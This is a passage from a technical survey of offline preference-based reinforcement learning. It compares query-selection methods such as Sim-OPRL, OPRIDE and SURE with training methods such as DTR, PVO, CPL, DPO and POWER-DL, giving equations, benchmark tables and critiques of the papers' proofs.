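$$H\Big(\frac1M\sum_m q_m\Big) - \frac1M\sum_m H(q_m), \qquad H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

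The two scores treat near-ties differently. If half of the networks predict 51% and the other half 49%, disagreement is at its maximum of 0.25, but the information gain is only 0.0003 bits because every network predicts a probability close to 50%. If the predictions are 95% and 5%, disagreement is still 0.25, but the information gain is 0.71 bits.

Shin and colleagues tested both scores on five tasks where constant or zero rewards lead to poor policies. They computed the labels from the true reward. In the table, a policy trained on the true reward scores 100 and a random policy scores 0.

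| Task | Random pairs | Disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 |
| Running robot, random data | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 |
| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 |

These results used 10 labels in the small maze, 15 in the medium maze and 200 for the running robot. According to the article's discussion, choosing pairs by disagreement beat choosing them at random on all five tasks, but in its table random choice scored higher on merging traffic. Each score is an average of only three runs. If the middle run is given two thirds of the weight, the lead from using disagreement in the medium maze shrinks from 14.8 points to 0.8.

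Six volunteers also taught the medium maze task. Selecting questions by disagreement again did best, scoring 122.6 compared with 134.6 for the true reward. However, the method selected only from 100 random questions that each volunteer had already answered.

### Asking about simulated behaviour

Sim-OPRL, Pace and colleagues' method, is designed to collect human judgments only about policies that could be optimal. Like LEASE, it creates new segments in a learned simulation, but a person rather than the reward model judges them.

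1. Train five transition models on the archive and five reward models on the answers so far.
2. For each reward model, train a policy in the simulation, with a penalty where the transition models disagree.
3. Let these policies produce simulated trajectories. Ask about the pair from two different policies on which the reward models' preference probabilities differ most.
4. Add the answer, refit the reward models and return to step 2.

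The method is therefore pessimistic about transitions but optimistic about rewards, since it looks for policies that might be best. After the last question, it trains the final policy with penalties for uncertainty about both.

The guarantee splits the value gap into a transition term and a reward term. Let $\hat T$ be the pessimistic transition model. Write $J_{\hat T}(\pi)$ for the return of $\pi$ in this model under the true reward, and $\hat J_{\hat T}(\pi)$ for its return there under the pessimistic reward. Let $\pi_{\text{off}}$ be the policy that maximises $J_{\hat T}$, which is the best that the archive would allow if the true reward were available. Then

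$$\begin{aligned}
J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) &\le J(\pi^*) - \hat J_{\hat T}(\hat\pi) \\
&\le J(\pi^*) - \hat J_{\hat T}(\pi_{\text{off}}) \\
&\le \underbrace{J(\pi^*) - J_{\hat T}(\pi^*)}_{\text{transition term}} + \underbrace{J_{\hat T}(\pi_{\text{off}}) - \hat J_{\hat T}(\pi_{\text{off}})}_{\text{reward term}}.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line uses pessimism, and the second holds because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy in the pessimistic model. The third line adds and subtracts $J_{\hat T}(\pi_{\text{off}})$, which is at least $J_{\hat T}(\pi^*)$.

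The transition term has the same bound as in FREEHAND, including the coverage coefficient $C_P$. For the reward term, Pace and colleagues give

$$2\kappa\sqrt{\frac{c\,\log(\mathcal N/p)}{n}},$$

without the reward coverage coefficient $C_r$. Their corresponding bound for OPRL multiplies this by a coverage coefficient, because OPRL's questions come from the archive and the bound must transfer what people said about recorded trajectories to those of the optimal policy. Sim-OPRL does not need this transfer. As long as the true reward is still plausible, $\pi_{\text{off}}$ is among the candidate policies. The method asks about the two candidates whose comparison is most uncertain, so any comparison between $\pi_{\text{off}}$ and another candidate is at most as uncertain. The coefficient $C_P$ remains because people's judgements of simulated trajectories provide no information about where actions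 really lead.

The argument is persuasive, but the proof has a gap. It shows that each plausible reward function has a small average error on the judged pairs, then applies the same bound to the average, over pairs, of the largest disagreement between plausible functions. Suppose there are 100 pairs and 100 plausible functions, each wrong by 0.5 on a different pair and right on the rest. Every function has an average error of 0.005, but the largest disagreement on every pair is 0.5. A complete bound needs another factor for how many times reward functions in the class can agree on the earlier pairs and still disagree on the next. The proof for OPRL has the same gap.

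The split also shows that a larger archive reduces the number of labels needed by shrinking the transition term. If the transition term is $\varepsilon_T$ and the target gap is $\varepsilon$, the number of labels grows as $1/(\varepsilon-\varepsilon_T)^2$. For a target gap of 20, reducing the transition term from 10 to 5 reduces the number of labels by a factor of 2.25. Pace and colleagues confirmed this effect of archive size in a small artificial task.

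They also counted the labels each method needed to reach a return of at least 80, where the best possible is 100. The last column shows an online method, which can act in the real environment.

| Task | OPRL, random | OPRL, disagreement | Sim-OPRL | Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small artificial task | 32 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid world | 105 | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four rooms | 92 | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Running robot, random data | 108 | 71 | 50 | 36 |
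| Sepsis treatment | not reached | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Sim-OPRL needed fewer labels than OPRL on every task, although outside the artificial task and sepsis treatment it needed only 23% to 30% fewer than choosing by disagreement. A program computed all the labels, so the experiments do not test whether people can judge simulated trajectories. A doctor may be able to assess an invented patient history, and Pace and colleagues point out that using invented histories avoids showing real patients' records. Judging a robot's simulated movements is harder if the model predicts only joint angles, because somebody must first turn the angles into a realistic video.

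### Pairs on which value functions disagree

OPRIDE asks about recorded segments, as OPRL does, but chooses them by value instead of reward. After each answer, it fits several reward models and trains a value function $V_i$ for each with an offline learner such as IQL. It then picks the two segments that maximise

$$\Big|\big[V_i(\sigma^1)-V_j(\sigma^1)\big]-\big[V_i(\sigma^0)-V_j(\sigma^0)\big]\Big|.$$

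If one value function assigns 8 to the first segment and 3 to the second, and another assigns them 4 and 6, the score is $|(8-4)-(3-6)| = 7$. The functions disagree widely about which segment is better. In a task that never ends, subtracting the second bracket also cancels the effect of the arbitrary constant in the predicted rewards.

Irrelevant uncertainty has less effect on values. If a state offers a good action, its value hardly depends on the unknown reward of a bad action there. But the rule doesn't account for whether a good policy would reach the segment. Two value functions may differ greatly in a remote corner of a maze that every sensible route avoids.

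The theoretical version deals with this problem by comparing only policies that could be optimal, much like Sim-OPRL. It runs the chosen policies to produce the trajectories that people judge. Apart from constants and logarithms, its expected value gap is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{N(1-\gamma)^2}} + \kappa\sqrt{\frac{d_E}{n(1-\gamma)}},$$

where $C$ measures how well the archive covers the optimal policy. The *Eluder dimension* $d_E$ is roughly the longest series of questions in which no answer follows from the earlier ones. This is the kind of factor missing from the bound for Sim-OPRL. For linear rewards with $d$ features, it is about $d$. (*OPRIDE* puts $\kappa$ under the root, but converting squared errors in probability to squared errors in return requires $\kappa^2$ there.)

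A second theorem covers the case where people are asked only about recorded trajectories. It adds a term for how well the archive covers the states on the optimal policy's path, and this term also vanishes as the archive grows. The article omits the proof of this term, and the result can't hold in general. When the two operators never mix their habits, their archive covers every state and action, but people can't identify the best sequence from any number of comparisons. (With discounting, the example needs slightly different rewards.) Assuming that a single Markov policy recorded the data would rule out this counterexample.

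### Shortening the horizon where values vary

The other part of OPRIDE changes the final training step. Where the Q-estimates of the ensemble vary most, the learner uses a smaller discount factor:

$$\hat\gamma(s,a) = \begin{cases}\gamma_{\text{small}} & \text{if the variance of } Q_i(s,a) \text{ is in the top } m\% \text{ of the batch,}\\ \gamma & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The best settings in the experiments were $\gamma_{\text{small}} = 0.7$ and $m = 30$. If the next state's value is 50, lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.7 reduces its contribution to the target from 49.5 to 35. The predicted reward of the uncertain action stays the same.

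This can prevent a bad choice. In the two-action example, $\gamma = 0.9$, the common action has a predicted reward of 0.5, and the bad, rare action has a predicted reward of 1. Suppose the ensemble disagrees about the rare action, which lowers that action's discount factor to 0.7. The common action is then worth $0.5 + 0.9 \times 5 = 5$ and the rare one is worth $1 + 0.7 \times 5 = 4.5$, so the learner correctly picks the common action.

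However, the result depends on the arbitrary constant in the rewards. Subtracting 1 from both predictions gives −0.5 and 0, which fit every comparison as well as the original predictions do. Always taking the rare action is now worth 0, while taking the common action once and then the rare one is worth −0.5, so the learner picks the rare action. A smaller discount factor is pessimistic only when later values are positive, and when they are negative it makes uncertain actions look better. Anyone using this method with preference labels should therefore fix the zero point of the rewards first.

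### What ten questions achieved

*OPRIDE* tests the method mainly on simulated robot-arm tasks, with ten questions per task. Every archive has 1,000 trajectories, 50 from a noisy scripted policy and the rest from a version of it that often acts at random. Across the 24 tasks, OPRIDE averages 61.3, compared with 52.5 for information-directed reward learning (IDRL), 35.6 for the Preference Transformer and 32.9 for OPRL. IDRL chooses questions that should help identify the best of several candidate policies. OPRIDE's lead is smaller in mazes with a four-legged robot, where it scores 56.8, compared with 52.8 for IDRL and 50.4 for the Preference Transformer.

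For four of the arm tasks, the article also gives scores for different numbers of questions.

| Task | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammering | 50.3 | 75.9 | 79.1 | 79.5 | 79.9 |
| Pushing a coffee cup | 56.7 | 55.3 | 58.9 | 59.4 | 59.5 |
| Taking an object apart | 26.6 | 30.6 | 35.7 | 37.2 | 38.3 |
| Pushing a block | 50.9 | 76.8 | 82.7 | 83.6 | 84.0 |

Most of the improvement comes within the first 30 questions, but asking ten questions did not always help much. With every reward set to zero, the same offline learner scored 57.5 on pushing a block, about the same as OPRIDE's 59.1 in the main experiment. The questions helped much more on a sweeping task, where the learner scored 29.0 with zero rewards and OPRIDE scored 78.5.

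An ablation on seven tasks tests OPRIDE's rule for choosing questions separately from its variable discount factor. The Preference Transformer, with an ordinary discount factor, averaged 45.8. Using the variable discount factor with random questions gave an average of 58.1, and replacing those questions with OPRIDE's raised it to 83.5. Choosing questions by disagreement between reward models gave 56.8, no better than random choice in this test. OPRIDE's rule thus contributed about twice as much as the discount factor, but much of its gain came from two tasks. Its questions raised the score from 28.7 to 78.5 on sweeping and from 13.8 to 79.0 on peg insertion. The average gain on the other five tasks was 12.6 points.

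Another comparison in the article tests reducing the discount factor against reducing the reward, but it also changes how the questions were chosen, because the scores for reducing the reward are those of PDS with random questions. The large advantage it shows for reducing the discount factor may therefore come partly from the choice of questions. With random questions for both, PDS averages 46.6 and the variable discount factor averages 58.1.

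On two tasks, the method's scores varied considerably with its settings, although the article describes it as robust to the choice of $\gamma_{\text{small}}$. On a task of picking objects from a bin, the score was 93.3 with $\gamma_{\text{small}} = 0.7$, 72.1 with 0.5 and 70.9 with 0.95. On closing a tap, it was 73.1 with $m = 30$ and 58.7 with $m = 40$. Finding the best settings requires running policies in the environment, which a truly offline user can't do.

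OPRIDE beat all four alternatives in a test on five Atari games where people provided the answers. In Breakout, it scored 256.7 and the next best method scored 153.7. Each of 15 people made 50 comparisons per game, so this test used far more than ten questions.

### Labels on the path of a good policy

SURE (Successor-Guided Uncertainty Reduction), which Zhang and colleagues developed, follows the error analysis most directly. It asks for numerical rewards of single transitions, not for comparisons. After $b$ labels, the reward model's uncertainty at a state-action pair is

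$$\sigma_b(s,a) = \sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_b^{-1}\phi(s,a)},$$

the same quantity that PDS uses for its penalty. If rewards and transitions are linear in the features $\phi$, then with high probability

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \Gamma(D) + \frac{2\alpha_b}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb E_{d^{\pi^*}}\big[\sigma_b(s,a)^2\big]},$$

where $\alpha_b$ sets the confidence level. The first term bounds the offline learner's optimisation shortfall, and the second bounds the undervaluation of the optimal policy. More labels can shrink only the second term of the bound, and they do so only where the optimal policy goes.

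The claim that $\Gamma(D)$ doesn't depend on the labels needs a small correction. The proof uses the best policy for the predicted reward, which changes with the labels, and it assumes that this policy stays within the recorded data, which may not hold. Applying the learner's guarantee to the true optimal policy instead gives a term that doesn't depend on the labels.

For a given distribution $\mu$ over state-action pairs, Zhang and colleagues calculate exactly how much one more label reduces the average of $\sigma_b^2$. When the features only identify the pairs, the reduction is

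$$\frac{\mu(s,a)}{(m+1)(m+2)},$$

where $m$ is the number of labels that the pair already has. Suppose the optimal policy spends 10% of its time in one pair and 1% in another. The frequent pair should get three labels before a first label for the rare pair becomes equally useful.

Since the optimal policy's occupancy is unknown, SURE replaces it with an estimate based on *successor features*,

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big].$$

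If the features identify the pairs, this vector lists the expected discounted number of visits to each pair after starting from $(s,a)$. SURE takes the recorded transitions with the highest current Q-values as targets. It then calculates how often the current policy would go from each unlabelled transition to these targets, with later visits discounted. SURE averages over the targets, rescales the results so that they add up to one, and mixes them with the distribution of the recordings. With $\rho_b$ for the mixture, the final score is

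$$\rho_b(s,a)\,\frac{\sigma_b(s,a)^2}{1+\sigma_b(s,a)^2}.$$

This is easier to compute than the exact reduction but spreads the labels less. In the example above, if both pairs are equally common in the archive, SURE would give the frequent pair 18 labels instead of three before the rare pair caught up. A dead end next to the goal also gets a high score because a high-value state can be reached from it, even if no good policy's route passes through it.

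In small tasks that satisfy the assumptions exactly, the simplification did no harm. With 48 states, SURE and the exact rule both needed 12 labels to reach 95% of the return from a fully labelled archive, while random choice needed 132. The table covers larger tasks with learned features and shows the percentage of distinct states each method had to label to reach 80% or 95% of the return from a fully labelled archive. Two of its columns show methods that each use only one factor of SURE's score.

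| Task | Target | SURE | Random | IDRL | Reachability only | Uncertainty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 80% | 0.05 | 1.22 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Medium maze | 95% | 0.20 | 2.25 | 0.32 | 1.46 | 1.96 |
| Large maze | 80% | 0.06 | 2.38 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 2.12 |
| Large maze | 95% | 0.15 | 2.88 | 0.64 | 2.51 | 2.79 |
| Running robot | 80% | 0.30 | 0.36 | 2.20 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Running robot | 95% | 0.71 | 7.06 | 6.18 | 4.10 | 2.49 |

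For the running robot, almost any choice of labels was enough to reach 80%, and selection mattered only for the last part of the improvement. Even a small percentage can mean many labels because the archives are large. If nearly all the states in the medium maze's two million transitions are distinct, 0.20% is about 4,000 labels. A sensor or a compute-heavy simulation could supply that many, but it would be a lot of work for a person.

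### From numerical labels to comparisons

The division into a data term and a reward term would also apply to comparisons. The successor features would too, because they depend only on the policy and the transitions. With comparisons, the relevant uncertainty is about how much higher the optimal policy's value is than that of a reference behaviour. The method of Zhu and colleagues already measures this uncertainty for linear rewards.

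Let $z = \bar\phi_{\pi^*} - v$ be the difference between the average features of the optimal policy and those of the reference, and let $x$ be the difference between the summed features of two segments. If $q$ is the predicted preference probability, an answer carries weight $w = q(1-q)$. Let $\Lambda$ be the corresponding weighted sum over the earlier answers, plus the identity matrix. Asking about the pair then reduces the squared uncertainty $z^\top\Lambda^{-1}z$ by approximately

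$$\frac{w\,(z^\top\Lambda^{-1}x)^2}{1+w\,x^\top\Lambda^{-1}x}.$$

A question is therefore valuable if the two segments differ in the same way as the optimal policy differs from the reference, and if the answer isn't obvious in advance. The weight is only 0.01 at $q = 0.99$, compared with 0.25 at $q = 0.5$. Choosing questions this way would require using an estimate in place of the optimal policy, as in SURE. There are also more candidates to search, since 2,000 segments form about two million pairs. Zhang and colleagues didn't test comparisons, so it is unknown whether SURE's savings would carry over to them.

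### When an early mistake steers later questions

All of these methods choose questions with a reward model that may still be badly wrong. In methods that follow promising policies, if the model overrates some behaviour, the candidate policies adopt it and people's answers correct the model, as in online training. But if the model underrates good behaviour, the candidates avoid it and people are never asked about it.

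For example, suppose one of the first answers Sim-OPRL receives is a misclick against the best route through a building. A proper confidence set would still include reward functions that favour this route, because a single answer is weak evidence. The practical version has only five reward models, all fitted to samples of the same few answers. If all five give the route a low reward, no candidate policy takes it, and later questions will probably concern other routes.

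SURE's results are consistent with this problem. In the large maze, choosing by reachability alone achieved 80% of the full return with 0.16% of the states labelled, but needed 2.51% to achieve 95%, almost as much as random choice. When Zhang and colleagues started a maze task with labels from only one area, choosing by reachability kept favouring places near those labels, while choosing by uncertainty favoured the unexplored areas where labels were more useful.

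SURE has two safeguards. Its first 64 labels in the larger tasks are a random sample, and the mixture $\rho_b$ always includes some of the archive's own distribution. A region that looks worthless therefore keeps a positive score and can be selected once labels have reduced the uncertainty elsewhere.

A random start needs enough labels to be useful. For the running robot, Shin and colleagues found that choosing questions by disagreement beat random choice more clearly after 50 initial questions than after 25. They suspect that 25 answers were too few to train an ensemble whose disagreements were informative. This may also explain why disagreement did no better than random choice with ten questions in the OPRIDE experiments.

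OPRIDE uses disagreement within an ensemble both to choose questions and to reduce the discount factor, so errors shared across the ensemble affect both steps. If all the value functions overrate the same behaviour, the method neither selects questions about it nor estimates its value more cautiously.

Selection can also make the answers less reliable. Choosing comparisons on which reward models disagree often picks near-ties, which people judge least consistently. This problem doesn't show up in most of the experiments because a program computed the labels from the true reward.

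Choosing some pairs at random protects against several of these problems. If the answers to those pairs stay out of the reward model's training data, they also provide an unbiased test of the model. The smallest budgets allow too few answers for a precise test. If the model predicts 80% of answers correctly, the standard error of its measured accuracy is about 6 percentage points with 50 random pairs and about 13 with ten.

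## Training methods that depend less on the predicted rewards

Even well-chosen comparisons leave errors in the predicted rewards. Comparisons constrain the total reward of a segment better than the reward of any single step, and they are most informative about behaviour that people have seen. A training method can therefore rely less on the predictions that the labels hardly constrain. The variable discount factor in *OPRIDE* is a mild example, because it only reduces how much later value an uncertain action receives. Other methods change the training objective, and some don't use a separate reward model.

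### Keeping the policy close to recorded trajectories

Offline learners such as IQL can join the beginning of one recording to the end of another. This helps when the learner has the true rewards, but with predicted rewards a single overrated step can make a bad combination look best. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. One recording goes from state 1 through state 3 to state 5, another from 1 through 4 to 6, and a third from 2 through 4 to 5. The reward model predicts 3 for the step from 4 to 5, but the true reward is 2. Starting in state 1, a learner that maximises predicted value goes through 4 to 5. No recording contains that whole route, and it is worse than the recorded route through 3. A learner that compares only complete recordings from state 1 picks the route through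 3.

Their method, DTR, keeps the reward model but ties the policy to complete recordings. The policy is a Decision Transformer, a sequence network that takes the recent states and actions, together with the return that remains to be earned, and outputs the next action. During training, this return is the sum of predicted rewards over the rest of the recording. DTR minimises

$$L_{\text{DT}} - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i Q(s_i, \hat a_i)\Big],$$

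where $L_{\text{DT}}$ is the squared error in reproducing the recorded actions and states, $\hat a_i$ is the network's own action, and $Q$ is a critic trained on the predicted rewards. The weight $\lambda$ starts at zero and grows during training, so the policy first learns to reproduce recordings and only later shifts towards actions that the critic rates highly.

DTR also changes the relabelling step. Tu and colleagues found that their reward models gave nearly the same reward to very different state-action pairs. Rescaling the ensemble's average spreads the predictions out but also magnifies their errors, so DTR rescales each model's output separately before averaging.

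DTR protects only partially against errors in the predicted rewards. If overrated behaviour fills a whole recording, that recording gets a high predicted return and DTR imitates it. DTR also makes it harder to combine recordings when the combination really is better.

On nine locomotion datasets with crowd workers' labels, DTR averaged 82.9 and IQL 73.3. A Decision Transformer without a critic averaged 67.5, so imitation alone wasn't enough to produce DTR's lead. Without one hopping dataset, where DTR scored 90.7 and IQL 50.8, DTR's lead over IQL shrinks from 9.6 points to 5.8. On six robot-hand datasets, DTR averaged 49.1 and IQL 38.1, but the plain Decision Transformer beat DTR on both pen-turning datasets. Changing the reward model can help about as much, since C-DPR with the simpler learner TD3BC did nearly as well as DTR on nine locomotion datasets.

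Tu and colleagues also prove a bound on the value gap, but it doesn't explain these results. The bound assumes that the learner plans for the worst plausible reward function, as FREEHAND does, whereas DTR trains on an average of reward models. The bound also requires the policy to be a "measurable function" of the data, which only means that the data determine the policy. Tu and colleagues interpret this condition as a reason to imitate recorded trajectories, but CQL and IQL satisfy it too.

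### Matching segments instead of steps

Preference-based Value Optimization (PVO) keeps the reward model's predictions for whole segments but not their division among steps. Kang and Oh (2026), in *Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization*, start from the reward that a critic implies. If the Bellman equation holds, the reward for a recorded transition is

$$r_Q(s,a,s') = Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s'),$$

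apart from luck in the transition. IQL trains $Q$ so that this implied reward matches $\hat r(s,a)$ at every step. PVO instead draws pairs of segments from the archive and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\bigg[\Big(\sum_{\sigma^1} r_Q - \sum_{\sigma^0} r_Q - \big[\hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^0)\big]\Big)^2\bigg].$$

Only the difference between the two segments' totals has to match, so a constant error at every step cancels when the segments have equal length, as it does in the comparisons. The rest of the algorithm is IQL.

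If the reward model overrates one step in a 25-step segment by 1, training with IQL's loss adds the whole error to the value of that step's action. PVO's loss would be just as low if the error were spread evenly, with each of the 25 steps overrated by 0.04. In these experiments the policy imitates recorded actions with weight $\exp(10(Q-V))$, so a false advantage of 1 multiplies an action's weight by about 22,000, while a false advantage of 0.04 multiplies it by about 1.5.

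Kang and Oh hypothesise that this smoothing explains why PVO works. The loss is the same for any division of reward with the same total, so whether the reward is spread evenly depends on how the network generalises. PVO may also take a correct reward for a brief event, such as pressing a button, and spread it over neighbouring steps. It cannot correct a wrong total either. If the reward model gives full credit to a robot that reaches for the button and then stops, PVO's critic learns the same mistake.

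Kang and Oh tested PVO on the eight robot-arm tasks of Choi and colleagues, with labels computed from the true reward. Averaged over runs with 500 and 1,000 labels, PVO's success rate was 67.6%, compared with 56.3% for IQL. On datasets that include expert recordings, the rates were 70.5% and 62.8%, but PVO's lead falls to 1 point when one dial-turning task is excluded. Better evidence is that two other offline learners, TD3BC and XQL, both improved substantially with the new loss.

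Collecting labels as ranked lists helped more than using PVO's loss. With independent pairs, PVO succeeded in 66.2% of attempts with 500 labels and 69.1% with 1,000, well below LiRE's results with ranked lists and ordinary IQL. PVO could train on a reward model fitted to ranked lists, but Kang and Oh did not test this.

To guarantee a value gap of at most $\varepsilon$, PVO needs a number of labels and recordings proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. The analysed version contains no pessimism, so its guarantee, unlike FREEHAND's, depends on how well the data cover every policy that the critics might produce. But PVO avoids FREEHAND's intractable worst-case search. The practical version restricts the policy to recorded actions, as IQL does, which probably makes up for some of the missing pessimism.

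Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a related change for language models in *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*. They train a value model in advance instead of a reward model, arguing that no new information about reward arrives after people finish comparing answers.

### Marking every step of a clip as good or bad

In *Binary Reward Labeling*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use the preference labels as rewards instead of fitting a reward model. They assign a reward of +1 to every step of a preferred clip and −1 to every step of a rejected one, then run an ordinary offline learner on the judged clips.

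Labelling every step of a preferred clip 1 and every step of a rejected clip −1 provably fits the preferences best if rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and no state-action pair occurs twice. The loss falls whenever a preferred clip's total reward rises or a rejected clip's total falls, and without repeated pairs each reward can change independently, so every reward moves to its limit. A reward model with enough freedom to memorise its data would produce the same rewards. The rewards that best fit the preferences are therefore not necessarily close to the true rewards, since a clip that barely wins gets the same rewards as one that wins easily.

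Without a reward model, the offline learner has to do the generalising itself. If a state-action pair occurs in several clips, and those clips win a share $q$ of their comparisons, the pair's average reward is $2q-1$, which ranks pairs in the same order as the ideal score in DPR. Rare behaviour remains a problem. If the bad action in the two-action example wins three of its four comparisons, its average reward is 0.5. The common action is mostly compared with itself, so its average reward is about 0 and the learner prefers the bad action.

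Xu and colleagues tested the method on nine locomotion datasets with clips of 20 steps and noisy computed labels. It averaged 65.2, compared with 56.2 for an ordinary reward model and 85.0 for the true rewards, and it beat the reward model on seven of the nine datasets. It nearly matched the true rewards on the mixed expert and medium data for the walking and hopping robots, probably because the preferred clip in a pair is often the expert one. On the hopping robot's replay data, where quality varies much more, it scored 28.5, compared with 94.1 for the true rewards.

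These tests didn't use the unjudged archive. Leaving it out suits cases where people have judged most of the data, but when labels are scarce, it gives up the main advantage of relabelling.

### Fitting values or policies directly to the answers

PVO's implied reward can also replace the reward model completely. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, put it into the Bradley–Terry formula:

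$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \Phi\Big(\sum_{\sigma^1}\big[Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')\big] - \sum_{\sigma^0}\big[Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')\big]\Big).$$

Maximising the likelihood of the preference answers then trains the critic directly, and an offline learner such as IQL supplies $V$ and the policy. This removes a network and a training stage, but $r_Q$ is still a reward model. It has the same undetermined constant and the same problem of dividing one label among many steps.

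IPL has done poorly in later comparisons. In Choi and colleagues' experiments on the eight robot-arm tasks, as quoted by Kang and Oh, its average success rate was 26.9%, compared with 42.1% for an ordinary reward model with IQL. In Xu and colleagues' locomotion experiments, IPL averaged 39.0, about 17 points below the ordinary reward model, even though it could also use the full archive. One possible reason is that its critic has to learn the goal and the long-run effects of actions at the same time.

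Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), from a 2024 paper of that name by Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, removes the critic as well. It assumes that people judge by regret, so that a segment's total advantage determines how often it wins. If the objective also includes a bonus for randomness with strength $\alpha$, the optimal policy satisfies $A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$. The policy can therefore take the place of the advantages:

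$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \Phi\Big(\alpha\sum_{\sigma^1}\log \pi(a \mid s) - \alpha\sum_{\sigma^0}\log \pi(a \mid s)\Big).$$

Training now resembles ordinary classification, without Bellman targets that could pass errors back to earlier steps. But the policy is only right if people consider later consequences when comparing clips. Suppose a robot must cross an empty room before it can receive any reward, and people judge only what happens within each clip. All clips of the empty room then look equally good, so the policy can't learn from the comparisons which way to go.

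The formula also doesn't constrain the probabilities of actions that nobody has judged. Suppose a policy chooses actions A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a person prefers A to B. With $\alpha = 1$, the loss on this preference is 0.47. If the probabilities change to 0.1, 0.01 and 0.89, the loss falls to 0.10 because A is now ten times as likely as B. But the policy now takes C 89% of the time, even though nobody has judged it. Adding an imitation term can discourage this.

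### When one comparison misleads the policy

Language models have a well-known method of the same kind, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It starts from the goal of earning reward while staying close to an initial model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, so the policy determines all reward differences between answers to the same prompt. DPO puts these differences into the Bradley–Terry loss:

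$$-\log \Phi\Big(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\Big),$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected one.

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, prove that this can fail in two ways. A bad answer that appears in few comparisons may win by chance, and training then makes it common. A good answer may lose by chance, and training then makes an already good model worse. They give an example of each, with three answers whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the first, the best answer is well covered, but DPO and several variants still lose more than 0.15 of reward with a probability of at least 10%, however many comparisons $N$ there are. In the second, the initial model is already the best available, and training lowers its reward by more than 0.1 with at least the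 same probability.

The 10% matches a simple calculation. If each of $N$ comparisons includes the rare answer with probability $1/N$, the answer appears in exactly one of them with probability at least $1/e$. If its reward is 1 lower than its competitor's, it wins that comparison with probability $1/(1+e) \approx 0.27$, and the product of these probabilities is about 0.10. The rare answer must become rarer as the dataset grows, so more data may still help on a fixed problem. The result shows that a trained model can stay close to the initial model without staying close to the data. Staying close to one means staying close to the other if the initial model produced the compared answers, and in that case a variant of DPO with a stronger penalty has a guarantee.

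Rashidinejad and Tian's alternative, POWER-DL, deals with the two failures separately. Against overrated answers, it chooses the policy for the worst plausible reward, as FREEHAND does, and replaces the penalty for leaving the initial model with a bonus for weighted entropy, $-\beta\sum_y w(y)\,\pi(y)\log\pi(y)$. Setting the derivative of reward plus bonus to zero, with the probabilities held to a sum of one, gives

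$$r(y^+) - r(y^-) = \beta\Big(w(y^+)\big[\log\pi(y^+)+1\big] - w(y^-)\big[\log\pi(y^-)+1\big]\Big).$$

This difference again goes into the Bradley–Terry loss, so there is still no separate reward network. The initial model no longer appears in the loss, so the policy can move far from that model where the comparisons support it. The guarantee compares the learned policy with the best policy the data cover.

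POWER-DL changes the labels during training to counter the problem of underrated answers. If the label of a rare, untrustworthy comparison moves towards the predicted probability, the factor $p-y$ in the Bradley–Terry gradient shrinks and the comparison stops pulling the policy away from the initial model. This is harmful if the comparison was right, so the two parts of POWER-DL have to be balanced.

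Across several set-ups, POWER-DL improved on DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 11.5 on Arena-Hard, two tests in which another language model judges the answers. These gains were measured on one-step problems. In sequential control, a policy that avoids poorly covered actions can still end up in poorly covered states.

*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) adds pessimism in a simpler way. For each policy $\pi$, it considers the reward function that minimises

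$$J(r,\pi) + \frac1\alpha\,\ell(r,D),$$

where $J(r,\pi)$ is the policy's return under $r$ and $\ell$ is the preference loss. The chosen reward function therefore makes the policy look bad while still fitting the answers reasonably well. A smaller $\alpha$ demands a closer fit and so allows less pessimism. The value gap shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ if the comparisons cover the optimal policy.

### Learning many behaviours before choosing one

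A policy can learn many behaviours from the archive before any labels exist, so the comparisons are needed only to select one. OPPO, an early method of this type from *Beyond Reward* by Kang, Shi and colleagues (2023), compresses each trajectory into a short vector $z$ and trains a policy $\pi(a \mid s,z)$ to reproduce the trajectory from its vector. It then searches for a vector $z^*$ close to the vectors of preferred trajectories and far from those of rejected ones, and deploys $\pi(a \mid s,z^*)$. Since the policy learns by imitation, it can't be expected to do much better than the recorded trajectories.

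*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* introduces FB-PbRL, which learns where actions lead instead of only imitating them. It trains two networks on the archive. Their product $F(s,a,z)^\top B(s',a')$ estimates the expected discounted number of visits to $(s',a')$ after starting from $(s,a)$ and following policy $\pi_z$, relative to that pair's share of the archive. Given a reward function, the right task vector and its Q-function are

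$$z_r = \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[B(s,a)\,r(s,a)\big], \qquad Q(s,a) = F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r.$$

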